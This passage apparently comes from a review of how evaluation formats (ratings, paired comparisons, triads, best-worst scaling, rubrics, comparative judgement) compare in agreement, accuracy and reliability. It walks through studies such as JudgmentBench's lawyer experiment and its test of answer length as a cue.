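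Agreement was again higher for pairs. The intraclass correlation for the average of 12 people was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings, and a version of kappa for single answers was 0.23 for pairs and 0.14 for ratings. Any two people agreed little even with pairs, and the averages are reliable only because they combine many answers. Reaching 0.77 with ratings would take about 25 people instead of 12.

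But both statistics count it as disagreement when one person rates more harshly than another (the intraclass correlation is the absolute agreement version), and paired choices cannot show such a difference. So the gap between the formats partly reflects how people use the rating scale. The researchers could have reduced it by subtracting each person's average rating, but they do not report that comparison.

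The two formats also ordered the videos rather differently. Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.44, or 0.46 with tied answers included. Without ties, 0.44 would mean that the formats put 72% of all possible pairs of videos in the same order. Some of the difference is expected, because a video's rating applies to that video alone, while its score in the pair task also depends on the video next to it, so a mediocre video does well beside a terrible one.

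Despite this, both formats gave the same result for the systems that produced the gestures. The best system's lead was larger over a much weaker system than over a slightly weaker one. Wolfert and colleagues conclude that no strong evidence favors either format.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people do three tasks of ten questions each. In the first, they rated how well a caption described an image, from 1 to 5. In the second, they saw two images, each with its own caption, and chose the better match. In the third, they chose the better of two captions for one image. To compare the tasks, the researchers converted the ratings into choices and left out ties.

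| Task | Average agreement between two people | Cohen's kappa | Average gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, converted into choices | 85% | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Two images with a caption each | 95% | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| Two captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 1.2 |

The last column shows how far apart the items were, in points, according to earlier ratings by other people. (For the first task, it includes pairs that the researchers later left out as ties.) Choosing between two images was easy because the better match was usually obvious, and all the disagreement came from one person's answers to two questions. The third task is more informative because agreement was higher than in the rating task, even though its captions were slightly closer in quality. But the tasks used different items, and it may be easier to compare two captions when they describe the same picture. There were also only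 80 answers in total, four of them dissenting, so the result is weak evidence at best.

Researchers in other fields also report higher agreement for comparisons. In information retrieval, where assessors judge search results, Arabzadeh and Clarke treat this finding as established in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024), citing five earlier works. Zhao and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which people agreed more when they compared two translations side by side than when they marked errors in each translation separately.

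### Similar rankings and arguments for ratings

Higher agreement matters less if both formats lead to the same decision. In the experiment with four mouse speeds, Sageder and colleagues compared ratings with a ranking of all four speeds at once, so participants made no separate paired choices. They combined the answers with two voting methods. The Borda count gives an option points for its position in each person's ranking. The Schulze method is based on Condorcet's idea that an option should win if it beats every other option in one-on-one majority votes.

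Both voting methods produced the same complete order from the ratings as from the rankings. Taking the mean or median of the ratings instead left at least two speeds tied. The way the researchers combined the answers therefore made more difference than whether they collected ratings or rankings. However, the test was undemanding because it had only four options.

Wolfert and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison with a similar outcome. People judged physical strength from pictures of men's bodies, and the scores from paired comparisons and ratings were closely correlated. Hevner's paired comparisons and pile sorting gave different distances between items, but she does not report that the order of the items differed much.

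The arguments for ratings are mostly about how much information an answer gives, rather than about agreement. Wolfert and colleagues cite psychological studies in which questionnaires with four or fewer answers per question were less precise. Paired choices should lose precision too if they are like two-point scales, but the analogy is imperfect because a judge who sees two items together can find a clear difference between them even if both would be rated 4. Wolfert and colleagues also recommend ratings when comparing more than three systems, or when researchers need to know whether any of the systems is good.

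### Comparative judgement in education

Some schools and exam boards have markers compare pupils' work in pairs instead of giving each piece a mark, a method called comparative judgement. A computer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices and places every piece of work on one scale. Researchers commonly report very high reliability for this method, but their usual coefficient does not measure agreement between two markers.

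The coefficient is called scale separation reliability. It is the estimated share of the differences between scores that is real rather than due to error:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated values} - \text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated values}}$$

If the estimated values have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the coefficient is 0.75. Like the intraclass correlation, it is higher when the items vary more in quality. More comparisons also raise it, because they reduce the standard errors.

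*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 comparative judgement assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. Reliability was more likely to level off as comparisons were added when the judges were experts or fellow students than when they were novices.

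An average over many marks is also very reliable, so these figures do not show that people compare better than they mark. With 26 to 37 independent marks per essay, the average would reach a reliability of 0.90 even if the correlation between two markers' scores were only 0.20 to 0.26. A fair test would therefore set 30 comparisons per essay against 30 marks, although schools usually choose between many comparisons and one or two marks.

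The coefficient can also be too high when a system chooses pairs adaptively, by matching pieces of work with similar results so far. Tom Bramley found this inflation in a 2015 report for Cambridge Assessment, an exam research organisation. Adaptive selection should save effort, because a choice between very unequal essays provides little information.

Suppose all the essays are equally good and the markers choose at random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck will next meet other early winners. If it wins half of these comparisons, the model gives it a value as high as theirs. It seldom meets the early losers again, so there is little evidence to correct the mistake. The estimated values spread out, but the standard errors do not account for the effect of early luck on the choice of later opponents, so the formula counts part of this accidental spread as real.

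*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* lists two other situations in which the coefficient may be too high: when the essays differ little in true quality, and when markers have different ideas of what makes an essay good. In the second case, the coefficient may hide the disagreement that a school would want to know about.

An alternative is to divide the markers into two groups, estimate the values separately from each group's choices, and correlate the results. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe this split-halves method and scale separation reliability as the two widely used estimates. The split-halves method tests directly whether other markers would produce the same order. For a fair test, each group's pairs must not depend on the other group's choices, or chance results early on may affect both groups' estimates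 in the same way.

### What agreement can and cannot show

When different groups of judges produce similar rankings, a researcher can expect another group of similar people to rank the items in much the same way. But the researcher can also raise agreement just by narrowing the question. Hevner told her students to judge handwriting by its neatness and the evenness of its slant and letters, and to ignore its "character". They would probably have agreed less if she had asked which handwriting they liked.

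Pairs also narrow the question, because raters say which item is better but not how good either one is. In PPAINT, one expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's averaged 3.65. The first expert may have used the scale more harshly or may have thought less of the paintings. Pairs remove this difference in either case. That corrects an error if the expert was only scoring harshly, but if the expert thought less of the paintings, agreement rises because a real disagreement goes unrecorded.

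Judges may also agree because the format draws their attention to the same irrelevant feature. If two answers about the Moon appear side by side and one is twice as long, everyone may pick the longer one. The same judges might pay less attention to length when rating one answer at a time. They might then disagree more but produce a ranking that better reflects which answers are correct.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their rankings with the judgments of experts, who had sorted the paintings into high, medium and low quality after discussion. When the researchers drew one painting from each group, the pair rankings matched the experts' order 92% of the time and the ratings matched it 86% of the time. Because the groups also came from expert opinion, this result is still a form of agreement.

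## Experiments with an independent check on the ranking

To find out whether a format gives the right order, a researcher has to know that order without asking the judges. Researchers can use items with a measurable property, such as length, or make some items deliberately better than others. Neither method helps with matters of taste, where only the judge knows the answer. In those cases, researchers can show people several rankings built from their own answers and ask which one fits best.

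### Estimating the lengths of bars

Koczkodaj (1998), in *Testing the accuracy enhancement of pairwise comparisons by a Monte carlo experiment*, had students at Laurentian University in Canada estimate the lengths of bars on a computer screen. The program drew sets of three to six bars with random lengths and discarded any set in which one bar was more than five times as long as another. It first highlighted each bar in turn, and the student estimated its percentage of the total length. Then it showed the same bars in every possible pair, and the student estimated the ratio of their lengths.

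He chose random lengths to avoid a flaw in an earlier experiment by Thomas Saaty, in which people estimated the areas of five shapes. The largest shape covered 47% of the total area and the next largest 23.4%, so people could easily guess that one was twice as large as the other and be almost exactly right, but hardly anyone would guess 23.4%.

A student's ratios may contradict each other. If A is twice as long as B, and B is 1.5 times as long as C, then A should be three times as long as C, but the student may say 3.3. Koczkodaj used a method of Saaty's that finds a compromise. In this example, it gives A, B and C 56%, 27% and 17% of the total length. He then calculated the error of each set of estimates as

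$$\text{error} = \sum_i \frac{|w_i - v_i|}{v_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the true length of bar *i* and $w_i$ is the estimate.

| Number of bars | Average error, pairs | Average error, direct estimates | Direct error divided by paired error | Ratio expected from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2% | 11.6% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 13.2% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 15.2% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 16.6% | 4.4 | 2.4 |

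Koczkodaj's headline figure is larger than any of these ratios. For each of 533 trials, he divided the direct error by the paired error. The paper describes the division the other way round, which would give a figure below 1. The results averaged 5.02, which he reports as an improvement of over 500%. This average gives great weight to trials in which the paired error was very small. For example, if the direct error is 12% in each of two trials, and the paired error is 1% in one and 6% in the other, the ratios are 12 and 2. Their average is 7, although the total direct error is only 3.4 times the total paired error. Over all his trials, the average error was 3.98% for pairs and 14.07% for direct estimates, so pairs reduced the error by 72%.

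Pairs were more accurate in 96% of trials, but part of their advantage comes from the larger number of answers. With six bars, a student gave six direct estimates and 15 ratios, and each bar appeared in five ratios. If all answers have independent errors of the same relative size and the *n* bars are similar in length, combining the ratios makes the estimates more accurate by a factor of about √*n*. The last column of the table shows this factor, which would appear even if people judged pairs no better than single bars. Practice may explain some of the rest, because every student estimated the bars directly before seeing them in pairs.

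He also concluded that direct estimates get worse as the number of bars grows. That doesn't follow, because he summed the error over the bars, and the sum tends to rise with more bars. The average error per bar in the direct estimates falls from 3.9% with three bars to 2.8% with six.

### From lengths to preferences

The students said how many times longer one bar was than another, so each answer was a number, as in a rating. In an ordinary paired comparison, they would only have said which bar was longer. The crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues are closer to that format, because workers only chose the larger circle or the older face. Comparing usually led to fewer errors in those experiments too.

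Length also has a natural zero, so one bar can be twice as long as another, but nobody can say how many times better Moon answer A is than answer B. Bars differ in one visible respect, whereas two exam answers may differ in accuracy, clarity and style. A judge has to decide how much each matters, and may decide differently when the answers are side by side.

Some evidence suggests that the format makes more difference in subjective tasks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six of the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues, testing whether direct choices follow the same pattern as choices derived from scores. The p-values were lower for the tasks it describes as more subjective (ages, search results and advertising taglines), and it infers that the two kinds of answer differ more in such tasks. But p-values also depend on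 the amount of data, and the tasks had between 388 and 1,000 answers each. Even a real difference would not show which format is closer to what people prefer.

### Legal work at three intended levels

*JudgmentBench* is a dataset of answers written to differ in quality. Researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal software company Harvey released it in May 2026 and later revised it. They chose 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for the levels differed only in how well the model should do on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

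Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored each answer with a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria that earn or lose points. Lawyers alternated between the formats and never used both on the same task, so scoring could not prepare them for comparing the same answers, whereas the direct estimates in Koczkodaj's experiment may have done so. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 paired choices.

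The rankings are checked against the intended order of the answers, which is less certain than the length of a bar. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences between the answers realistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer over the intermediate one in 67. The GPT-5.4 check was itself a paired comparison, so it could only confirm that the differences can be detected when answers are compared in pairs.

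| Measure | Pairs | Rubrics | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that match the intended order* | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 93% | 60% | 50% |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 83% | 53% | 50% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% | 50% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |

*For rubrics, this is how often one lawyer's scores put two answers in the intended order, with ties counted as half.

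The lower four rows use the pooled answers of all the lawyers who judged a task. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the paired choices and averaged the rubric scores.

### Why one gap is so much larger than the other

Pairs beat rubrics by 13 percentage points on single judgements (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 19) and by 0.758 on rank correlation. The second gap looks much larger partly because the two measures use different scales, with guessing scoring 50% on the first and 0 on the second. If both scales ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, the scores for single judgements would be 0.34 for pairs and 0.08 for rubrics.

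Pooling turns a modest advantage per judgement into a large one. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels within a task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of making the intended choice, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, it will be right only about 64% of the time. Single choices were quite noisy. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the answers.

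A rank correlation over three levels is also coarse, since without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5, even if their average scores are almost equal. The 0.908 is an average of such correlations over 30 tasks.

The correlation would probably be even higher with more lawyers, so it does not measure how well one lawyer judges. The three lawyers with at most three years' experience matched the intended order in 75% of their single choices, a higher rate than the whole group's, but their rank correlation was only 0.571 because there were so few answers to pool. For rubrics, more lawyers might not help, because the averages settle on whatever order the rubric tends to produce. If this is not the intended order, extra scores make the averages more precise without correcting the ranking.

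Lawyers with 20 years or more of experience matched the intended order least often. They made the intended choice in 56% of pairs, and their rubric scores matched the intended order in 51%. There were only seven of them, so this may be chance. If it isn't, the intended order may not reflect what senior lawyers value, which would be a serious problem for using it to measure accuracy.

### What the rubrics measured

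The experiment changed two things at once. When judging pairs, lawyers compared two answers and gave an overall verdict. With rubrics, they looked at one answer at a time and checked it against a list of between 2 and 26 criteria. The advantage of pairs may therefore come from comparing answers, from judging each answer as a whole, or from both. Because lawyers never gave an answer a single overall score, such as 4 out of 5, the experiment doesn't show that pairs are better than simple rating scales.

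A rubric for the Moon question might give two points for saying that the Moon spins and one for saying that each spin takes as long as an orbit. A clear answer and a muddled one could both earn all three points. The legal rubrics also produced ties, in about three quarters of the researchers' comparisons of scores on individual criteria that award points. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

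Legal experts had written the rubrics for the tasks before anyone decided to vary the six qualities. The researchers examined five of the rubrics and matched 80% of the 84 items to one of those qualities, mostly completeness. An answer written to be more nuanced may therefore earn no extra points. The low score for rubrics would then reflect a mismatch between these rubrics and the answer key, and other rubrics might have done better.

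On 206 occasions, more than one lawyer used the rubrics to score the same answer, and the reliability coefficient was 0.442, which the researchers call moderate. This suggests that the rubrics measured something, though not the intended levels. Only three paired comparisons overlapped in this way, so there is no equivalent figure for pairs.

### Length as a cue

The better answers were also longer. A typical excellent answer had about twice as many words as the intermediate one and 38% more than the good one. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. The lawyers evidently did not just pick the longer answer, but any preference they had for longer answers would have made them look more accurate.

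To test this, 12 of the lawyers returned and judged new versions of 300 pairs that they had seen before. The excellent answer stayed the same. Claude wrote a new version of the good or intermediate answer, with the same quality instructions but a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent answer and $w_B$ the number in the original lower-level answer. If these were 1,000 and 500, the new answer should have 1,500 words, so that it exceeded the excellent answer by as much as it had previously fallen short. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer. They also randomised the order in which the two answers appeared.

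| Comparison | Number of pairs | Excellent answer preferred: original lengths | Excellent answer preferred: lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

With the lengths reversed, the lawyers preferred the supposedly worse answer more than half the time. The drop across all pairs was 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

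The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original advantage went with length. It assumes that length contributed an amount *L* in favour of the excellent answer at first and the same amount against it after the reversal, while everything else contributed *Q* both times:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

The solution is *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance. The confidence interval for this share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Under the model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if the answers had been equally long.

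The 66% is the share of the advantage associated with length, for whatever reason. The researchers do not conclude that this share was bias. Longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and attention to detail takes words. Rewriting an answer to a new length may also change its quality in other ways. In the example above, the new intermediate answer is three times as long as the old one, so it has room for points the old one left out.

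The main analysis found no clear evidence that the lawyers' choices depended on how much longer the better answer was. They made the intended choice in 64% of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 66% of those with the largest. The researchers suggest that lawyers may respond to which answer is longer rather than to how much longer it is. Length and other surface features, such as the number of headings, also predicted the lawyers' choices moderately well.

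The researchers report no rubric scores for the lengthened answers, so the test does not show whether pairs would still beat rubrics on answers of equal length. The 57% is close to the 54.2% that rubrics achieved on the original answers, but the comparison is unfair because length may have affected the rubric scores too, and the test left out pairs of good and intermediate answers.

All eight AI models that graded the same work also matched the intended order more often with pairs than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89% of the time with pairs and 47% with rubrics, and GPT-5.4 matched it 60% and 43% of the time. These results are hard to interpret because ranking the answers by word count alone would match the intended order 99.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 also deducted more rubric points from the longer, supposedly better answers, perhaps because they contained more text in which to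 find mistakes. Without deductions, the share of tasks in which its average score put the excellent answer above the intermediate one rose from 37% to 83%.

### Choosing among one's own rankings

Because there is no answer key for which paintings a person likes, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had people judge the results themselves. They asked 600 crowd workers to evaluate ten popular paintings in three formats: one to five stars, any positive whole number (magnitude estimation), and all 45 paired comparisons, without ties. A program turned each person's answers into three rankings and showed them unlabelled and in random order. The person then rated how well each ranking reflected their preferences.

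| Format | Average rating of the ranking, out of 5 | Times it was the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 4.30 | 243 |
| Stars | 3.89 | 107 |
| Magnitude estimation | 3.74 | 98 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the ranking from their paired choices 54% of the time, more than twice as often as either alternative. A separate group of 100 people used the formats in each of the six possible orders. The format used last tended to do better, perhaps because people remembered those answers, but all six groups preferred the ranking from pairs most often. The result therefore doesn't depend on practice the way Koczkodaj's might.

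This is direct evidence about preferences, and the participants did not know which format had produced which ranking. However, the check still compares one judgement with another. Someone who had just chosen one painting over another might look for that order in the rankings and favour the one that contained it, even if the choice did not reflect a lasting taste.

As in the experiment with Chinese paintings, comparing pairs had the advantage of repetition, because people judged each painting nine times in that format and only once in each of the others. Rating ten paintings with five levels of stars also produces at least five ties. Checco and Demartini do not explain how the program ordered tied paintings. If the order was arbitrary, people may have rejected some star rankings because of positions they had not chosen. If they had rated all ten paintings four or five times, they might have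 liked a ranking based on the average stars as much as the one from pairs.

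## Experiments with triads and larger sets

Larger sets need fewer questions than pairs, but they are useful only if people judge three or four items about as well as two, which few researchers have tested.

### Pairs, triads and sets of four

*A Comparison of Pairs, Triads and Quads in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Iacovou, Shirland and Thompson, 2010) reports the most direct test. In it, 93 people ranked the importance of 15 items, each using pairs, triads or sets of four. The people who compared pairs took significantly longer than the others. Triads gave the most accurate results, and sets of four gave the fewest cycles. The experiment found no difference in reliability or in how easy people thought the task was.

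The accuracy result favours triads but is hard to interpret. Only the person answering knows how important an item is to them, so an answer can be called accurate only if it is close to some other answer. In their abstract, Iacovou and colleagues do not define accuracy or say how large the differences were.

The groups also had only about 31 people each. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, and it will usually miss a difference half that size. So the formats may still differ in reliability and ease.

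Sets of four produce fewer cycles than pairs or triads even when people answer at random, because a ranking of four items cannot contain a cycle among any three of them. Someone who answered all 105 pairs of 15 items at random would produce about 114 cycles on average. If the same person ranked the items at random in the smallest designs that cover every pair, the average would be 105 cycles with 35 triads and about 95 with 19 sets of four. Fewer cycles in sets of four would suggest that people judged more consistently only if the reduction were larger than these chance differences.

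### Triads against sharing out 100 points

The same three researchers had already tested triads on a longer list. In *A Comparison Of Evaluation Techniques For Decision Analysis Involving Large Attribute Sets*, Thompson, Iacovou and Shirland (2006) asked 165 business students how important 20 features of a job were to them, such as benefits, an easy commute and flexible hours. They randomly assigned some students to divide 100 points among the features and others to rank the features in 69 triads, with ties allowed. The triads covered all 190 pairs of features, 17 of them twice.

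A computer program turned the triad rankings into weights. The targets were a gap of at least one unit between features that a student ranked next to each other, and at least two units between the first and last. Usually no set of weights could meet all these targets, so the program found the weights that minimized the squared shortfalls.

To measure reliability, the researchers gave some students in each group the questionnaire in reverse order. If order has no effect, both versions should produce the same average weights. The differences, summed over the 20 features, were 17.2 for triads and 20.9 for points.

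These totals are in different units. The points add up to 100, while the program makes the triad weights add up to 210. Unless the researchers rescaled the weights, the change was 8% of the total for triads and 21% for points, a much bigger gap than between the raw figures. A fair comparison would also have to account for how spread out the weights were in each format. Different students answered the two versions, so some of the change in both formats is due to chance, and the experiment did not measure test-retest reliability.

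Students rated the triads as slightly easier (4.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), although the triads took about four times as long. The difference in ratings was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.077).

Sharing out 100 points is also harder than rating each feature on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, because a student has to keep track of how many points are left. The experiment therefore doesn't show that triads are better than rating scales. The researchers had also helped to develop the triad method they were testing, and they acknowledge that they don't know which format gave the more accurate weights.

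### Overlapping sets and missing pairs

Ranking small overlapping sets is a much older idea. *A General Procedure for Obtaining Paired Comparisons from Multiple Rank Orders* (Gulliksen and Tucker, 1961) proposed it because paired comparison of many items takes too long and tires people. Each judge ranks several sets from a balanced design, and the researcher derives the pair results from the rankings. For example, 21 items form 210 pairs, and 21 sets of five can cover each pair exactly once. The judge then answers a tenth as many questions and reads 105 items instead of 420.

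To save more time, researchers may leave out some pairs or sets and infer the missing answers from the others. Madansky, a market researcher, shows how this can give the wrong result. He started with 100 rankings of five items and worked out how each person would have answered shorter questionnaires. One of these contained only five of the ten pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 1 and 5. Someone who prefers item 2 to item 1 and item 1 to item 5 should also prefer 2 to 5. But this kind of reasoning settled the order of 2 and 5 for only 31 of the 100 people. Of those 31, 61% preferred item 2, compared with 48% of the whole group.

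The second questionnaire asked for the best and worst item in three sets of four. The answers showed how 93 people ranked items 2 and 5 relative to each other, and 51% of them preferred item 2. This is much closer to the true figure but still puts the wrong item ahead. In both cases, the people whose answers show which of the two items they prefer may not be typical. Researchers can use everyone's answers by fitting a model such as Bradley-Terry, but the result then depends on whether the model is right.

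Madansky's imaginary respondents always follow their rankings, so his figures don't measure human error. But he describes how a larger set might change what people choose. A diner may prefer steak to chicken because chicken is harder to cook well. If the menu also includes fish, which is harder still, the diner may conclude that the chef is good and order the chicken. That order conflicts with the diner's choice between steak and chicken alone, though neither choice is careless.

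### How best and worst picks become scores

Suppose ten teachers each pick the best and the worst of the four Moon answers. Each answer's score is the share of teachers who picked it as best minus the share who picked it as worst.

| Answer | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +0.1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 8 | −0.8 |

C scored 0 because one teacher thought it was the best answer and another thought it was the worst, but an answer that nobody picked would also score 0. Scores also depend on the other items in the set. If the other three answers were worse than C, most teachers would pick it as best. Researchers with many items therefore show each one in several sets, alongside different items each time. According to Kiritchenko and Mohammad, this simple counting method gives results similar to those of more complicated statistical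 models.

*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) used best-worst scaling to score tweets by the strength of their emotion. It cites earlier evidence that twice as many sets as items is enough for reliable scores. A school with 100 answers would then need 200 sets of four, compared with 4,950 pairs if it compared every answer with every other.

If researchers need a full ranking, they can ask the judge to keep choosing among the remaining items. For example, after picking A as best and D as worst, a teacher chooses between B and C. *Empirical Investigation of Ranking vs Best–Worst Scaling Generated Preferences* compares this procedure, called successive best-worst scaling, with ordinary ranking for aspects of quality of life. With three items the extra step is unnecessary because, as Frick (2023) points out, picking the best and worst gives the same data as ranking all three.

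### Best-worst scaling against ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ratings, using the same number of annotations for each. Best-worst scaling had a split-half correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings. The advantage was larger with fewer annotations. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95.

But each best-worst question covers four terms, so in the full data workers looked at each term 80 times under best-worst scaling and 20 times under ratings. If we count looks instead of annotations, best-worst scaling needed 12 per term in each half of the data to reach 0.95, and ratings needed 10.

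The table gives the reported reliability for different kinds of terms. The last column estimates how reliable the ratings would have been with four times as many ratings, which would have made the number of looks equal. The estimate uses the standard formula for averaging judges.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Ratings | Four times as many ratings (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
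| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Phrases with an adverb such as "very" | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Phrases with a modal such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Positive phrases with a modal | 272 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Negative phrases with a modal | 95 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Phrases with a negator such as "not" | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
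| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

If workers had seen each term equally often in both formats, ratings would probably have been about as reliable as best-worst scaling for most kinds of terms. The clear exception is positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong". Workers' ratings of these phrases had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 0.81 for all terms, and the scores from the two formats had almost no correlation, compared with 0.93 for all terms.

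These phrases may be hard to rate alone because the worker has to decide whether "nothing wrong" is praise or only the absence of a complaint. Comparing a phrase with three other terms may be easier. But there are only 83 such phrases, and if they are all mildly positive, small inconsistencies will change their order in either format.

For these terms, best-worst scaling would save time if a question about four terms took less than about 3.3 times as long as a single rating.

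In experiments on first impressions of faces, best-worst scaling also had an advantage over ratings for individual judges. Group averages were almost the same in both formats, but each participant's own best-worst scores were more repeatable than their ratings and better at predicting their preferences in a third task. In another experiment, 73 children aged five and six judged how trustworthy faces looked, using one format or the other, and the best-worst answers were significantly more consistent between two sessions. Seeing the same face several times could explain some of this advantage too, because each item usually appears in several sets in best-worst scaling.

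### Best-worst scaling against full rankings

Liang, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, compared best-worst scaling with full rankings in three experiments. The two formats produced similar preferences, but best-worst scaling had higher test-retest reliability, even when the retest came only minutes later. In a full ranking, people must put every item in order, including those they neither like nor dislike. If they order those items arbitrarily, they may well order them differently next time.

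Liang also found that best-worst scaling was better at distinguishing between middling options. A single best-worst question leaves the middle of the set unordered. But over several questions, a middling item will sometimes appear with worse items and sometimes with better ones, so the number of times people pick it as best or worst shows roughly where it belongs.

Individual choices can still be quite inconsistent. When adolescents and adults made best-worst choices about health states on two occasions, the kappa between their first and second answers was 0.46 in both groups for best choices. For worst choices, it was 0.39 among adolescents and 0.41 among adults.

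Best-worst scaling did less well in *Two for the price of one*, by Huls, Lancsar and colleagues. They used discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options described by several features. Researchers normally ask only for the best option, but this study compared ways to get a second choice from each set. People found ranking the easiest method and liked it most. Picking the best option and then the next best gave the most statistically efficient second choices, those that allow the most precise estimates. Huls and colleagues prefer both of these methods to asking for the best and the worst.

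Researchers found that people's first and second choices reflected different preferences. This is a problem for the Plackett-Luce model, which uses the same latent values for every choice in a ranking. If people use different criteria for their second choice, a ranking of three items contains less information about their first choices than the model assumes.

### A slider against a choice of three

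Comparing items doesn't always make people's answers more consistent. *A Comparative Analysis of the Three-Alternative Forced Choice Method* (Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen, 2024) studied how much contrast people like in photographs of mountains. Nineteen people completed both parts of the experiment, and the analysis covers 15 of them.

In the first part, people saw three versions of the same photograph, with low, medium and high contrast, and chose the one they preferred. If they chose the low or high version, it became the medium version of the next three. If they chose the medium version, the next three differed less in contrast. This continued for 10 to 30 choices per photograph, usually until the last four answers were too similar to tell apart. The average of those four was the person's preferred contrast. In the second part, people saw one photograph at a time and moved a slider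 until they were satisfied with the contrast.

The experiment included 499 different photographs. To test consistency, the researchers showed 50 photographs a second time within the same batch of about 120, and ten others in all five batches. People were more consistent with the slider. They also generally chose less contrast with it, and the preferences from the two methods correlated poorly.

The slider gave more consistent answers than the three-way task, even though people moved it only once per photograph and made at least ten three-way choices about each. Repeated looks therefore do not always make answers more reliable. Tiredness may be one reason the three-way choices were less consistent, since a batch took about an hour and a half with them and eight minutes with the slider.

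The difference in time also favored the slider. A photograph repeated within a batch came back after a few minutes at most, when people could more easily remember their choice and their eyes had had less time to adapt to something else. Everyone had finished the three-way task before using the slider, so they had far more practice by then.

The starting points may also have affected how consistent the answers were. The slider stayed where the person had left it for the previous photograph. Someone who hardly moved it would choose nearly the same contrast every time, so their answers for repeated photographs would be close together whether or not they reflected a real preference. An intraclass correlation, which the researchers also calculated, isn't inflated by this habit, because it compares the differences between repeated answers with the differences between photographs. The three-way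 task began at a new random contrast for each photograph, so if people tended to stop near the starting point, their repeated answers would have been less consistent.

Cherepkova and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace the other. Because their results correlated poorly, the slider's greater consistency does not show that it measured people's preferences better. They also describe a 1976 experiment on frequency discrimination with the opposite result, in which forced choices gave more reliable thresholds than letting people adjust the stimulus.

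The study is also weak evidence about rating scales. With the slider, people changed the photograph itself and immediately saw the effect, whereas with a rating scale they would have had to give their opinion as a number. A slider is useful for finding the best level of something adjustable, such as contrast or volume, but it cannot be used to compare four finished exam answers.

### How much the triad experiments can support

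The three experiments with triads come from only two research teams, and each compared triads with something different. None compared them with ordinary ratings of one item at a time, and only Iacovou and colleagues compared them with pairs. Their finding that pairs take longer is plausible, because triads can cover the same items with a third of the questions. The finding that triads are more accurate needs to be replicated by another team that states how it defines accuracy. A useful test of reliability would have people judge the same items twice in each format, with equal time spent on each format. Otherwise, a format could appear more reliable just because people spent longer on it.

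## Measurements of time, fatigue and mental effort

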